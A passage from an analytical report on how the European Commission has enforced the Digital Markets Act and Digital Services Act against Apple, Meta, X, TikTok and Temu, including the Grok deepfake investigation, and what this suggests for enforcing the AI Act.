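This is a price cut for some developers but not others, depending on their previous contract. The Irish Times' *Apple introduces App Store changes* (2026) reported that the standard commission was falling from 30% to 26%. But Wolters Kluwer calculates that developers who had accepted Apple's special EU terms were paying about 20% when they used its payment system, so their rate rises.

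The commission on outside links is the most relevant to the fine. According to Wolters Kluwer, the two abolished fees totalled 7% to 15%, and some apps also owed the Core Technology Commission. The new standard rate is 15%. Developers that owed only the two abolished fees now pay at least as much as before, unless they qualify for the reduced rate.

The DMA requires steering to be free of charge but leaves some room for payment. In the Google case, the Commission accepted that an app store may charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but objected to a high fee on every purchase over an unduly long period. Apple's new 15% fee may or may not be acceptable under that approach. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite and a long-standing opponent of Apple, considers the new fees a violation of the DMA, according to Free Press Journal's *Apple Changes App Store Fees In EU After Long Legal Battle*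 (2026).

With its August terms, Apple also responded to a separate investigation, opened in June 2024, into how it treats apps that people install from outside the App Store. In its preliminary findings, the Commission had objected to the "Core Technology Fee" (€0.50 for each first annual installation above one million), to strict conditions for running a rival store, and to a confusing installation process. Apple replaced the fee with the 5% commission in the last row of the table and let more kinds of organisation run an app store or distribute apps from a website.

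The new charge helps some developers and hurts others. The developer of a free app with three million yearly installations and no sales owed €1 million a year under the old fee and owes nothing under the new terms. If an equally popular app sells €50 million of digital goods, its developer's bill rises from €1 million to €2.5 million.

In Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), the head of Aptoide, a rival app store, called Apple's announcement one of its most significant changes since the DMA began and said the end of the installation fee could make competition fairer. But Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for web apps, said Apple would still have a major advantage if it could take 5% of its competitors' sales. Apple still reviews every app that people install from outside its store, which it says is necessary to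 protect users.

According to Xinhua, each time the Commission made Apple open its system, Apple introduced new terms that preserved some of its control. This pattern suggests that Apple was renegotiating, giving up something at each stage but attaching conditions, rather than simply obeying or waiting for the courts.

### The daily penalties that Apple avoided

From late June 2025, Apple risked periodic penalty payments, which could have exceeded €50 million a day according to The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026). At €50 million a day, the payments would have matched the original fine after ten days and reached about €21 billion over the 418 days between the deadline and the August 2026 announcement.

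The Commission imposed no periodic penalties. When Apple announced its new terms, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not considering such penalties "at this stage" and would monitor what Apple did.

The €21 billion figure is a theoretical ceiling. The Commission would have needed a further decision to impose daily payments, judges could have reviewed that decision, and Apple would surely have changed its terms long before the payments reached that total. Still, the original fine reflected Apple's conduct up to April 2025, and only daily payments could penalise delay after the deadline. Without them, Apple could keep charging disputed fees while the Commission studied its proposals.

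Apple's latest terms took effect nearly 31 months after the DMA's obligations did. If Apple earned more than about €16 million a month in that period from restrictions and fees that the DMA forbids, it gained more than the €500 million it was fined. The true amount is unknown, partly because nobody has settled which fees are lawful.

Outsiders can't be sure why the Commission held back. Officials may have thought the talks were making progress, or that a court would find the limits on steering fees too unclear to justify a daily penalty. They may also have feared American retaliation. President Trump has called the EU's digital laws "non-tariff barriers", and EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) attributes weak enforcement in general to political interference by the Commission. If the problem was unclear law, later fines should be easier as the courts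 clarify it, but fear of tariffs would affect the next case against an American firm just as much.

Apple and the Commission also described the August terms differently. Apple said they resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. *Apple changes app distribution terms to end EU fight over DMA compliance* (Crofts, 2026) reported that Apple saw the move as an end to DMA scrutiny, while the Commission only "welcomed" it and promised to monitor the results, which falls short of deciding that the terms are lawful.

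Apple is still contesting the fine. On 7 July 2025, it asked the General Court to annul the decision. Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026) reported on 8 July 2026 that Apple had lost a separate case, in which the court upheld its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. That ruling removes one way for Apple to avoid the DMA but does not settle whether its steering terms broke the law.

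As far as the public record shows, in early December 2026 Apple's new terms apply, the European Commission is monitoring them, and the appeal is pending. The Commission's list of DMA news in mid-November included no ruling on Apple's fine and no closure of the investigation into outside apps. This is weak evidence that neither had happened, because the list also omitted Apple's August terms.

### Features that Apple held back

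Apple has also responded to the DMA by withholding products from European customers. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (June 2026) reported that Apple's delay of its new AI version of Siri in the EU had turned the law from a specialist debate into a consumer issue.

The DMA can give a gatekeeper a reason to delay. If Apple gives its own products access to an iPhone feature, it generally has to offer competitors effective access to the same feature. In March 2025, the Commission ordered Apple to give competitors' devices, such as smartwatches and headphones, easier pairing, faster data transfers and the ability to display iPhone notifications. Apple challenged the orders in court while introducing the changes in stages, and by December 2025 developers could test the new pairing and notification features.

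A company that doesn't launch a feature in the EU has nothing to share with rivals there. Waiting breaks no rule, so the Commission can't fine the company for it. European users go without the feature, and some of them will blame the law. A delay can therefore be a bargaining tactic, but it can also be caution about a duty whose limits are unclear, and outsiders can't tell which it is.

The comparison with AI safety rules is imperfect. The DMA is supposed to give people more choice, so a missing feature works against that aim. But if a developer keeps an unsafe model off the European market because of the AI Act, the Act has at least protected Europeans from direct use of that model.

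### Meta's revised advertising choice

After the fine, Meta's dispute with the Commission shifted to the version of its service with less personalised ads, introduced in November 2024. The Commission had asked for evidence of how that version worked in practice. Meta faced the same 60-day deadline and risk of daily penalties as Apple. In July 2025 the Commission announced that Meta still had more to do, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice*. Meta had filed its own court challenge on 4 July.

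An agreement followed on 8 December 2025, when the European Commission (2025) acknowledged Meta's undertaking to give users a new choice in January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for ads with more limited personalisation. The Commission called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks, although the November 2024 version had also promised less personalised ads. Outsiders could not easily judge how much had changed, because neither side published technical details, as heise online's *Meta offers EU users more choices for targeted advertising* pointed out.

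The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) concluded in March that Meta's new design still broke the law. It argued that Meta collected too much data for consent to be free and informed, and steered users with slanted wording and screen design. BEUC asked the Commission to impose periodic penalties where appropriate. BEUC is not neutral, since it campaigns for consumers and had wanted action against Meta from the start, but the Commission has not published a detailed assessment to compare with BEUC's.

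Wolters Kluwer compared the new choice with the Commission's decision of April 2025. A free option with less personalised ads answers the objections that users who refused were worse off and had no free alternative. It does not address the imbalance of power between Meta and its users, which the Commission had also cited as a reason their consent was not free. The Commission may have decided that the imbalance no longer mattered, or that it never mattered much by itself, but outsiders cannot tell because it has not published a decision.

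The investigation into Meta formally ended with the fine, but as far as the public record shows, the appeal and the Commission's supervision are continuing. The Commission said in its May 2026 annual report that it would gather evidence from Meta and others on the effects of the new choice and on how many people used it. The November news list recorded no finding that Meta now complied, no further penalty and no judgment on the fine.

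Meta was slow to comply, but it didn't wait for a court ruling before making changes. It made one change before the decision and another eight months after it, both under pressure. It paid nothing for the 14 months between November 2024 and January 2026, even though the Commission said during that period that Meta's changes were inadequate.

### How the Commission judges its own results

The European Commission published its first review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), on 28 April, a year after the fines and before Apple's latest terms. The Commission found the law "fit for purpose" and saw no need to amend it. It reported that rival browsers had gained many users through choice screens, that more than 40 companies had built services on people's right to transfer their data, and that new app stores had appeared on phones. A significant share of users had refused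 to let gatekeepers combine their data.

These changes are real, but most concern what companies now offer, so they are weaker evidence that markets have become competitive. The Commission was also assessing its own work after only two years, and it accepted that the DMA had not yet reached its full potential.

The review described constant dialogue with gatekeepers as the main enforcement method. By then, the Commission had opened seven non-compliance investigations. Two had ended in fines, one had ended after Apple changed its browser choice options, and four were still running. The review linked these cases to continuing compliance difficulties, including approaches by gatekeepers that "may delay or limit effective implementation".

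Neither industry nor campaigners accepted this account. *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reported complaints that the review ignored harm to consumers, businesses and European competitiveness. *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (Pingen, 2026) reported that gatekeepers had already objected to the law's costs and its effects on users during the consultation, which drew more than 450 submissions. EDRi saw great potential in the law but thought lax enforcement was letting gatekeepers keep their dominance. Companies that want a weaker law and campaigners who want tougher enforcement could both be expected to find fault, so their criticism is weak evidence of who is right.

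### Is negotiation a success or a delay?

The Commission's approach can be defended on the DMA's own terms, because the law exists to open markets and a fine does not bring developers new customers. If the Commission had fought Apple over every fee until the last appeal, developers might have spent years under the old terms. By negotiating, it got Apple to drop the installation fee and Meta to offer a new advertising choice on Facebook and Instagram. The threat of a daily penalty may have been enough without imposing one.

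The timing of the companies' concessions supports this defence. Apple made concessions after the preliminary findings, again on the day its deadline expired, and again weeks after Google's fine. Apple has complained that the threat of large fines leaves it no choice but to make changes. It wants a weaker law, so it has a motive to exaggerate the pressure, but its conduct is hard to explain if it thought the Commission would never act.

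Companies comply on time if they believe they will be penalised for missing the deadline, but Apple did not. The Commission spent nearly 14 months after the deadline assessing and negotiating over the June 2025 terms before Apple replaced them. Such bargaining can prolong itself, because a company can offer a partial change, wait months while the Commission studies it and hears from those affected, and then offer something slightly different if the answer is no. The ban on measures with an equivalent effect was meant to stop this, but it works only if the Commission is willing to declare a new version equivalent and fine the company for the delay.

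Wolters Kluwer also objects that the Commission negotiated in private, and that people affected by the result have no decision to challenge in court. Firms in a similar position can see that Apple now charges 15% on outside links and that the Commission "welcomed" it, but they don't know whether 15% is lawful, tolerated for now or the best the Commission could get.

The two cases probably raised companies' estimate of the chance of a first fine, since before April 2025 nobody knew whether the Commission would use the DMA against a large American company. But the cases also gave companies reason to expect that, after a fine, they could miss a deadline, offer partial changes and avoid daily penalties for a year or more. Such a delay would benefit a gatekeeper that earns steady income from a disputed fee. It could benefit an AI developer even more, because a model may be obsolete before 14 months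 of talks are over.

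## X and TikTok under the Digital Services Act

Apple and Meta were still negotiating their terms after the Commission had fined them, whereas TikTok negotiated earlier and paid no fine. On 5 December 2025, the Commission accepted TikTok's promises to improve its public archive of advertisements. The same day, it fined X €120 million, partly for failings in X's own advertising archive. The X and TikTok cases allow a rough comparison between a firm that fought and one that cooperated.

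### Two inadequate archives

The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable archive of the ads on their services, so that outsiders can look for scams, fake ads and covert influence campaigns. According to Pingen, X's archive did not clearly show what ads contained or who had paid for them, and X put obstacles in the way of people who wanted to use it. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, adds that some of the information was wrong.

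X's fine also covered two breaches that were not part of TikTok's settlement. One concerned the blue checkmark. When X was still Twitter, it verified the identities of people such as celebrities, journalists and politicians and gave them the mark for free. After Elon Musk bought the company, anyone could buy the mark without a meaningful identity check, and the Commission found that this deceived users and exposed them to impostors.

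The other breach involved researchers' access to data. The DSA gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data for studying risks to society, but X's terms banned them from collecting it automatically. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reported that X also applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews and set tight quotas.

| | X | TikTok |
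|---|---|---|
| Start of proceedings | 18 December 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
| Preliminary findings on the archive | July 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
| Result on 5 December 2025 | Three breaches, €120 million fine | Binding commitments, no finding of breach |
| Time from preliminary findings to result | About 17 months | Under 7 months |
| Last deadline for fixing the archive | Mid-January 2027 | About 5 December 2026 |

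### What TikTok promised

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* lists four promises by TikTok. It will show each ad in full, as users see it, including the web addresses behind its links. It will update its ad archive within 24 hours. It will disclose the audience the advertiser chose to target and totals by gender, age group and country for the people the ad reached. It will also add search options and filters.

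The deadlines for TikTok's commitments ranged from two to twelve months, so the earliest fell around February 2026 and the last around 5 December. The commitments bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

There appears to be no public report yet on whether TikTok has kept its commitments. The Commission said it would monitor compliance carefully but has not announced a result. Outsiders could check some of the commitments, for example by placing an ad and timing how long it takes to appear in the archive.

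TikTok had settled an earlier DSA case in August 2024 by agreeing to withdraw its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute that would get around the withdrawal. The settlement came only 105 days after proceedings began, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme* (2024), which adds that breaking a binding commitment is itself a breach of the DSA and can lead to a fine. Compliance was easier to verify in that case than it is for an ad archive, because anyone can see whether a rewards programme is still running, while an archive can look complete and still leave out thousands of ads.

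### Did cooperation pay?

Commissioner Virkkunen linked TikTok's treatment to its conduct, saying the Commission is ready to accept solid commitments "when platforms engage constructively". Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency of its advertising repository* reports that a senior official contrasted the two cases in similar terms, saying the main goal was compliance, not fines at all costs.

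The amount TikTok saved by settling is harder to estimate. The Commission fined X for three breaches together, based on their seriousness, their duration and the number of EU users affected. About €40 million of the total was for X's treatment of researchers, according to MEXC, a weak source for a figure of this kind. If that is right, the archive and the checkmark together accounted for about €80 million, and the archive alone for less. A fine on TikTok for the same failing could have been larger or smaller. It is also not publicly known whether the Commission would have accepted a similar settlement from X.

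TikTok also paid no fine for the period before the settlement, which weakens the incentive to obey the law from the start. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 40% chance that the Commission will investigate its archive, and expects a €50 million fine if it does, so the expected penalty is €20 million. If the platform believes it can always settle without a fine once the Commission objects, the expected penalty falls to zero, and waiting only postpones the cost of building a proper archive. An AI developer could reason the same way and release a model first, planning to promise better safeguards if the AI Office complains.

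The Commission can limit this problem by refusing to settle serious or repeated breaches, or by making settlements burdensome. TikTok's settlement was somewhat burdensome, since the company must make specific improvements over five years and risks a fine if it misses any of them. But a company that expects no fine for a first offence has little reason to avoid one.

### X's compliance after the fine

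X reacted angrily at first. EDRi noted in EUbusiness' *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* that X had closed the Commission's advertising account. Musk also called for the EU to be abolished.

X's formal response was more obedient. The Commission had given X 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to submit an action plan for the archive and researchers' access. In March 2026 X offered changes to the checkmark within the deadline. A Commission spokesman praised a "constructive exchange" and said the company had taken its obligation seriously, according to AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026).

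X then submitted its action plan, which went to the Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators that advises the Commission. On 15 June the Board judged the plan partly adequate but insufficient overall because its audit measures were insufficient. A month later the Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) described the arrangement as "enhanced supervision".

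*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists the changes X must make. X must give its ad archive better search and faster responses, publish more information about each ad, and let outside software query the archive directly. It must also give eligible researchers free access to public data after quicker screening, and stop forbidding them by contract to collect that data automatically. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes. It must then submit an independent audit and carry out any recommendations from the auditors.

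X's last deadline for a better archive falls only about six weeks after TikTok's. X, which fought, will have kept its old archive slightly longer than TikTok, which cooperated. X will also face an outside audit, which was not among TikTok's announced commitments.

As of early December 2026, it is too soon to say that X has complied. It has met the procedural deadlines, but the date for finishing the work is more than a month away. The July approval did not cover the checkmark, and the Commission has not announced whether X's changes to it are sufficient.

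It is unclear whether X has paid the fine. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed payment, but it also says X complied with one of two options, paying or providing a financial guarantee until the courts decide. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that when reporters asked which option X had chosen, the Commission replied that it did not usually discuss such transactions.

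X's conduct still gives some reason to think that fines and deadlines work. Its owner wants to abolish the EU, yet the company submitted its proposals on time, apparently to avoid daily penalties. But the Commission accepted a plan that national regulators considered inadequate, which is less reassuring. Officials may have judged that a flawed plan in force was better than months of dispute over a perfect one, but other firms could conclude that a partial offer is enough.

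X has also faced pressure from outside the Commission. Alaphilippe, who runs the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab, points out that German courts granted Democracy Reporting International access to X data for research on the Hungarian elections. Firms that expect the Commission to be lenient may therefore still have to worry about private lawsuits.

### The Commission's reluctance to publish

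Other firms can learn from a punishment only if they know what it was for. The Commission announced the fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and did not publish its reasoning. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who oppose the DSA, released the full decision in late January 2026. EU DisinfoLab had already asked the Commission for it, but the Commission resisted, arguing that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". The Commission published the 181-page text months after the Republicans did, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

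The Commission may have been right about cooperation. Companies hand over internal documents more readily if they trust officials to protect business secrets, and the legal process for removing those secrets takes time. But the delay in publishing the decision kept useful information from other platforms. Under the decision, a platform may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their location or ban automated collection by contract. The Commission also rejected X's argument that it should issue more guidelines before enforcing the law, holding that the DSA was enforceable as it stood. That reasoning was worth publicising because AI developers might make the same argument about the AI Act.

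Alaphilippe read the silence as a sign that the Commission was afraid to enforce the DSA, and thought this gave X little reason to fear the law. That seems too strong, since the Commission did fine X during trade talks with the United States. In Jahangir's *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*, Mathias Vermeulen, public policy director at AWO, offered another explanation for the timing. The Commission had just won a court case involving Amazon that strengthened its legal position, and members of the European Parliament were seeking an inquiry into whether it had enforced the DSA forcefully enough. If Vermeulen is right, backing down would also have hurt the Commission politically, which can make a regulator's threats more believable.

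### The appeals and the charge of bias

On 16 February 2026, X's companies, X.AI Holdings (an affiliate linked to the AI developer xAI) and Musk filed three appeals with the General Court, the first challenges to a DSA fine. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises X.AI Holdings' eight arguments.

Three of the arguments in the appeal are about who is liable. The Commission treated Musk and the companies as a single economic unit and held them responsible together. X.AI Holdings replies that the Commission never designated it under the DSA, that the law does not reach everyone with a financial link to a platform, and that the Commission failed to prove that the single unit existed. A win could matter well beyond X, because it might let a wealthy owner confine liability to a subsidiary with little money. The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record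 €120 million fine* put Musk's wealth at about $490 billion. The fine was about 0.03% of that, but it is a substantial sum for a company that reportedly lost €753 million in 2022.

In its fourth argument, X.AI Holdings says the Commission did not properly notify it of the objections, relied on evidence it had not disclosed and refused full access to the file. In the next three, the company disputes the Commission's reading of the rules on deceptive design, ad archives and researchers' access to data. Its last argument is that the Commission calculated the fine wrongly, explained it poorly and did not allow for the novelty of the offence. X.AI Holdings also says the fine covers a period before the company existed.

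The finding on the checkmark may be the most vulnerable to challenge. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, noted before the reasoning was public that X still required buyers to give a phone number and ran a separate verification scheme for politicians and companies. ITIF's *The X Fine Highlights Europe's Growing Regulatory Overreach* (2025), from an American think tank, objected that companies innovate by changing their products and that this change had been widely publicized. But Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School wrote in *The EU's Fine Against X Is Not About Speech or Censorship* that X was clearly violating "some pretty basic legal requirements".

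X also called the Commission's investigation "incomplete and superficial" and said that the violations of its rights pointed to "prosecutorial bias", according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. Alliance Defending Freedom, an American legal group that supports the appeal, claims in *X v. The European Commission* (2026) that the Commission targeted X for its commitment to free speech. It also reports X's complaint that the Commission acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge at once.

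The Commission responded that it always follows due process, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026), and has presented the fine as a matter of transparency rather than speech. It told The Record that it would defend its position in court.

The Commission both investigates and decides cases against every platform, so this arrangement is not evidence of hostility to X in particular. EU Law Analysis (2025) pointed out that nearly half of the companies with services under the strictest DSA rules are not American. Correcting the three breaches did not require X to remove any posts.

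X could reply that a Chinese-owned competitor with a similar failing was not fined. The Commission's handling of TikTok's treatment of researchers, on which it issued preliminary findings in October 2025, may be a fairer test. If TikTok again settles without a fine, for a failing that reportedly cost X €40 million, the Commission will need to explain why.

The General Court had not ruled by early December 2026. If X won only on procedure, the Commission could correct its mistakes and decide again, though that would take years more. A cut in the fine would lower what firms expect to pay but leave the rules intact. But if the judges held that the Commission had read extra duties into the articles on archives and data, every large platform could do less. TikTok would then have promised five years of improvements that the law may not have required, and other firms would have good reason to litigate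 instead of cooperating. A clear win for the Commission would encourage firms to cooperate, since they could no longer hope that the courts would reject its interpretation.

### TikTok's next case

TikTok's settlement closed only part of the Commission's investigation. In 2026 the Commission issued three more sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July and the "For You" feed in November.

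According to the November findings, the feed can draw users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Each video may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row can damage people's mental health. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators concluded that TikTok had itself identified some of the risks but had neither analysed them properly nor introduced effective safeguards. For instance, tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

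TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The Commission has not made a final decision.

The Commission now wants TikTok's recommendations to depend on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. This is a harder test of TikTok's willingness to cooperate than ending a rewards programme and improving an ad archive, which probably cost it little. A Commission official said the case was "addressing a business model". If TikTok can settle by offering a few more settings while keeping its feed largely unchanged, other firms will learn that they can settle even when the breach is profitable.

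## Temu, Grok and the duty to assess risks

The Commission fined X for breaking fairly specific rules. Outsiders can check, for example, whether an ad archive works. A frontier AI developer's most important duty under the AI Act is vaguer. It has to assess the dangers of its own model, and the Commission then has to decide whether the assessment was good enough. The first penalty for failing at a similar task came on 28 May 2026, when the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million under the DSA for a poor risk assessment. The Commission is also investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok, xAI's chatbot, before adding it to the social network.

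### Two similar duties

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, releasing or using those models. They must also evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

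| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Its own platform or search engine | Its own general-purpose model |
| Typical risks | Illegal goods and content, harm to children, damage to elections | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control |
| Testing the law names | None in particular | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
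| Must the company publish the assessment? | Yes, though it may remove confidential parts | Not in full |

Both laws rely on a company's account of its own product, which it knows better than any official does but has reason to present favourably. Under both, a careless assessment is itself a breach, so the Commission doesn't have to show that it caused a particular harm.

The AI Act is clearer than the Digital Services Act about the evidence a risk assessment needs. A developer that never tested its model has broken the law, whatever it wrote about the risks, while a platform can dispute how much testing the Digital Services Act requires when it says "diligently". But researchers and campaigners can check the platforms' reports for gaps, whereas AI developers send their assessments to the AI Office, whose small staff must do most of the checking.

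OpenAI will soon have to satisfy both laws, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA.

### The defects in Temu's assessment

*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) traces the case back to complaints that the consumer organisation BEUC filed in May 2024. The Commission sent Temu two requests for information that year and opened proceedings on 31 October. It issued preliminary findings on 28 July 2025 and fined Temu ten months later. The proceedings took about 19 months, roughly five months less than those against X that ended in a fine.

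The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three defects in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. First, Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service. Even if unsafe goods are a problem for marketplaces in general, that doesn't show how common they are on Temu. The Commission thought Temu should have drawn on public reports and testing. It had made a similar complaint in its preliminary findings, according to Spielwarenmesse's *Commission finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

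Temu also seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across illegal products. To show this, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy goods as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had small parts that could come off and choke a child.

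Temu had also not properly assessed how the design of its service could spread illegal goods, through its recommendations or the influencers it pays to promote products. Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University told Jahangir that the Commission had never before treated influencer marketing as a risk factor of this kind. Goanta thinks a marketplace has to show that it understands and controls the consequences of its business, even when they reach other companies' platforms. Under a similar reading of the AI Act, a developer would have to consider what happens when other firms build its model into their products.

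Test purchases can provide good evidence that a marketplace has misjudged how many of its products are unsafe. In a hypothetical example, a marketplace believes 2% of its chargers are unsafe. If testers buy 50 at random, they should expect about one failure. If 30 fail, the estimate is wrong, even if the company wrote its report carefully.

The results don't show how many of Temu's products are illegal overall, because the Commission's announcement gave no exact percentages and its testers bought from categories where regulators might expect problems. They are still hard to reconcile with a low estimate of how many chargers and toys are illegal. Customs and market surveillance authorities had also recorded high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested, and BEUC had found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

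The case against Temu was about whether the platform had ways to detect and prevent illegal products, not about "100 or 200 illegal products", one official said, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. The same reasoning would help with AI. A developer cannot prevent every misuse of a model, but officials can ask whether the developer has a working method for finding out what people could do with it.

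Temu called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the decision concerned its first DSA assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The Commission had also read an interim assessment from 2025, but it did fine Temu over a first attempt. AI developers should therefore not count on avoiding penalties for flawed early assessments under the AI Act.

The fine itself may worry them less. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* puts it at about 0.4% of the group's revenue. That implies revenue of roughly €50 billion and a maximum fine of about €3 billion, so Temu's fine was about a fifteenth of the maximum. For an AI developer with revenue of €10 billion, the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum would be €20 million.

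### The action plan and a second case

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted a science-based "state-of-the-art risk assessment" with proper vetting of goods and traders. In mid-August, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* (Tar and Crofts, 2026) reported that two Temu companies, PDD Holdings and Whaleco Technology, had appealed against the fine. There is no sign of a judgment yet.

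The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October, almost exactly on the timetable it had set in May. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu promised to do five things:

- analyse the risks of its own platform;
- use reliable metrics to measure whether its safeguards work;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods;
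- look at how sellers use its features to promote such goods.

All five are ways of studying the problem, which makes sense because the breach was a failure to study it. The first test is an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. Temu has four months to produce it, presumably until late February 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the fine has led to a better assessment.

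Euronews' headline that day was *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Only three weeks later, on 17 November, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu, this time for doing too little to reduce the risk of illegal products.

The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check those it receives. Temu has labelled toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. The number of inspections and human moderators has not kept up with the number of listings. Traders can commit many serious infringements before Temu suspends them, and if Temu closes a trader's shop, the trader can keep selling through another.

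If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine Temu again, up to the same 6% limit. The Commission treats whether a company understood its risks and whether it did enough about them as separate questions, and a company can fail both. It accepted Temu's plan on the first question but still pursued the second. This is tougher than its treatment of Apple, which negotiated over one set of fees for more than a year without a further penalty.

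AliExpress, another marketplace, has so far been treated more leniently than Temu. In June 2025 it avoided a fine over matters such as advertising transparency by giving binding commitments. On the same day, the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risks of illegal products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. Temu received similar findings a month later, but Jahangir described this part of the AliExpress case as still active on the day of Temu's fine. The Commission has not publicly explained why Temu's case moved faster, so other firms can't tell whether AliExpress got more time by cooperating or the Commission had better evidence against Temu.

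### Is the duty too vague to enforce?

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) argues that the DSA's risk duties are unfair to platforms. A platform has to report why its own service is dangerous and what it is doing about it, then wait for the Commission to decide whether that is enough. The firm calls this self-incrimination. It accepts that loose wording gives the Commission room to develop its approach, but thinks the same wording leaves companies unsure how to comply.

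The complaint has some merit. The Commission used Temu's list of high-risk categories against it in November, and investigators had used TikTok's internal documents similarly. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should write as little as possible about its risks.

Temu's fine gives companies a reason not to keep their risk assessments vague, because the Commission punished Temu for the vagueness of its 2024 assessment. A company that describes a danger honestly and then ignores it risks a case about its safeguards instead. Companies can avoid both problems by finding the risks and acting on them, which is the purpose of the law. But this works only if the Commission is good at spotting vague assessments. If it catches few of them, vagueness may still cost companies less.

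The charge of unfairness is also weaker in Temu's case than it would be in a borderline case, because a company doesn't need detailed guidelines to know that an assessment of its own service should contain evidence about that service. Harder cases will come when a company has done serious work and the Commission disagrees with its conclusions. AI developers who follow the Code of Practice at least have a clearer idea of what a good assessment looks like.

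### Grok and the missing assessment

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexualised poses. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

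The Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok on 26 January 2026. It could not yet enforce the AI Act against model developers, so it acted against X as a platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) raises two main questions. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing. The second is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform, as the DSA requires for major new functions.

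Of the DSA's duties, this second one is probably the most like the decision facing managers of a frontier AI company, because it applies before release. X appears to have a weak case. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, X carried out no risk assessment before integrating Grok. The Commission has so far said only that it is looking into the matter.

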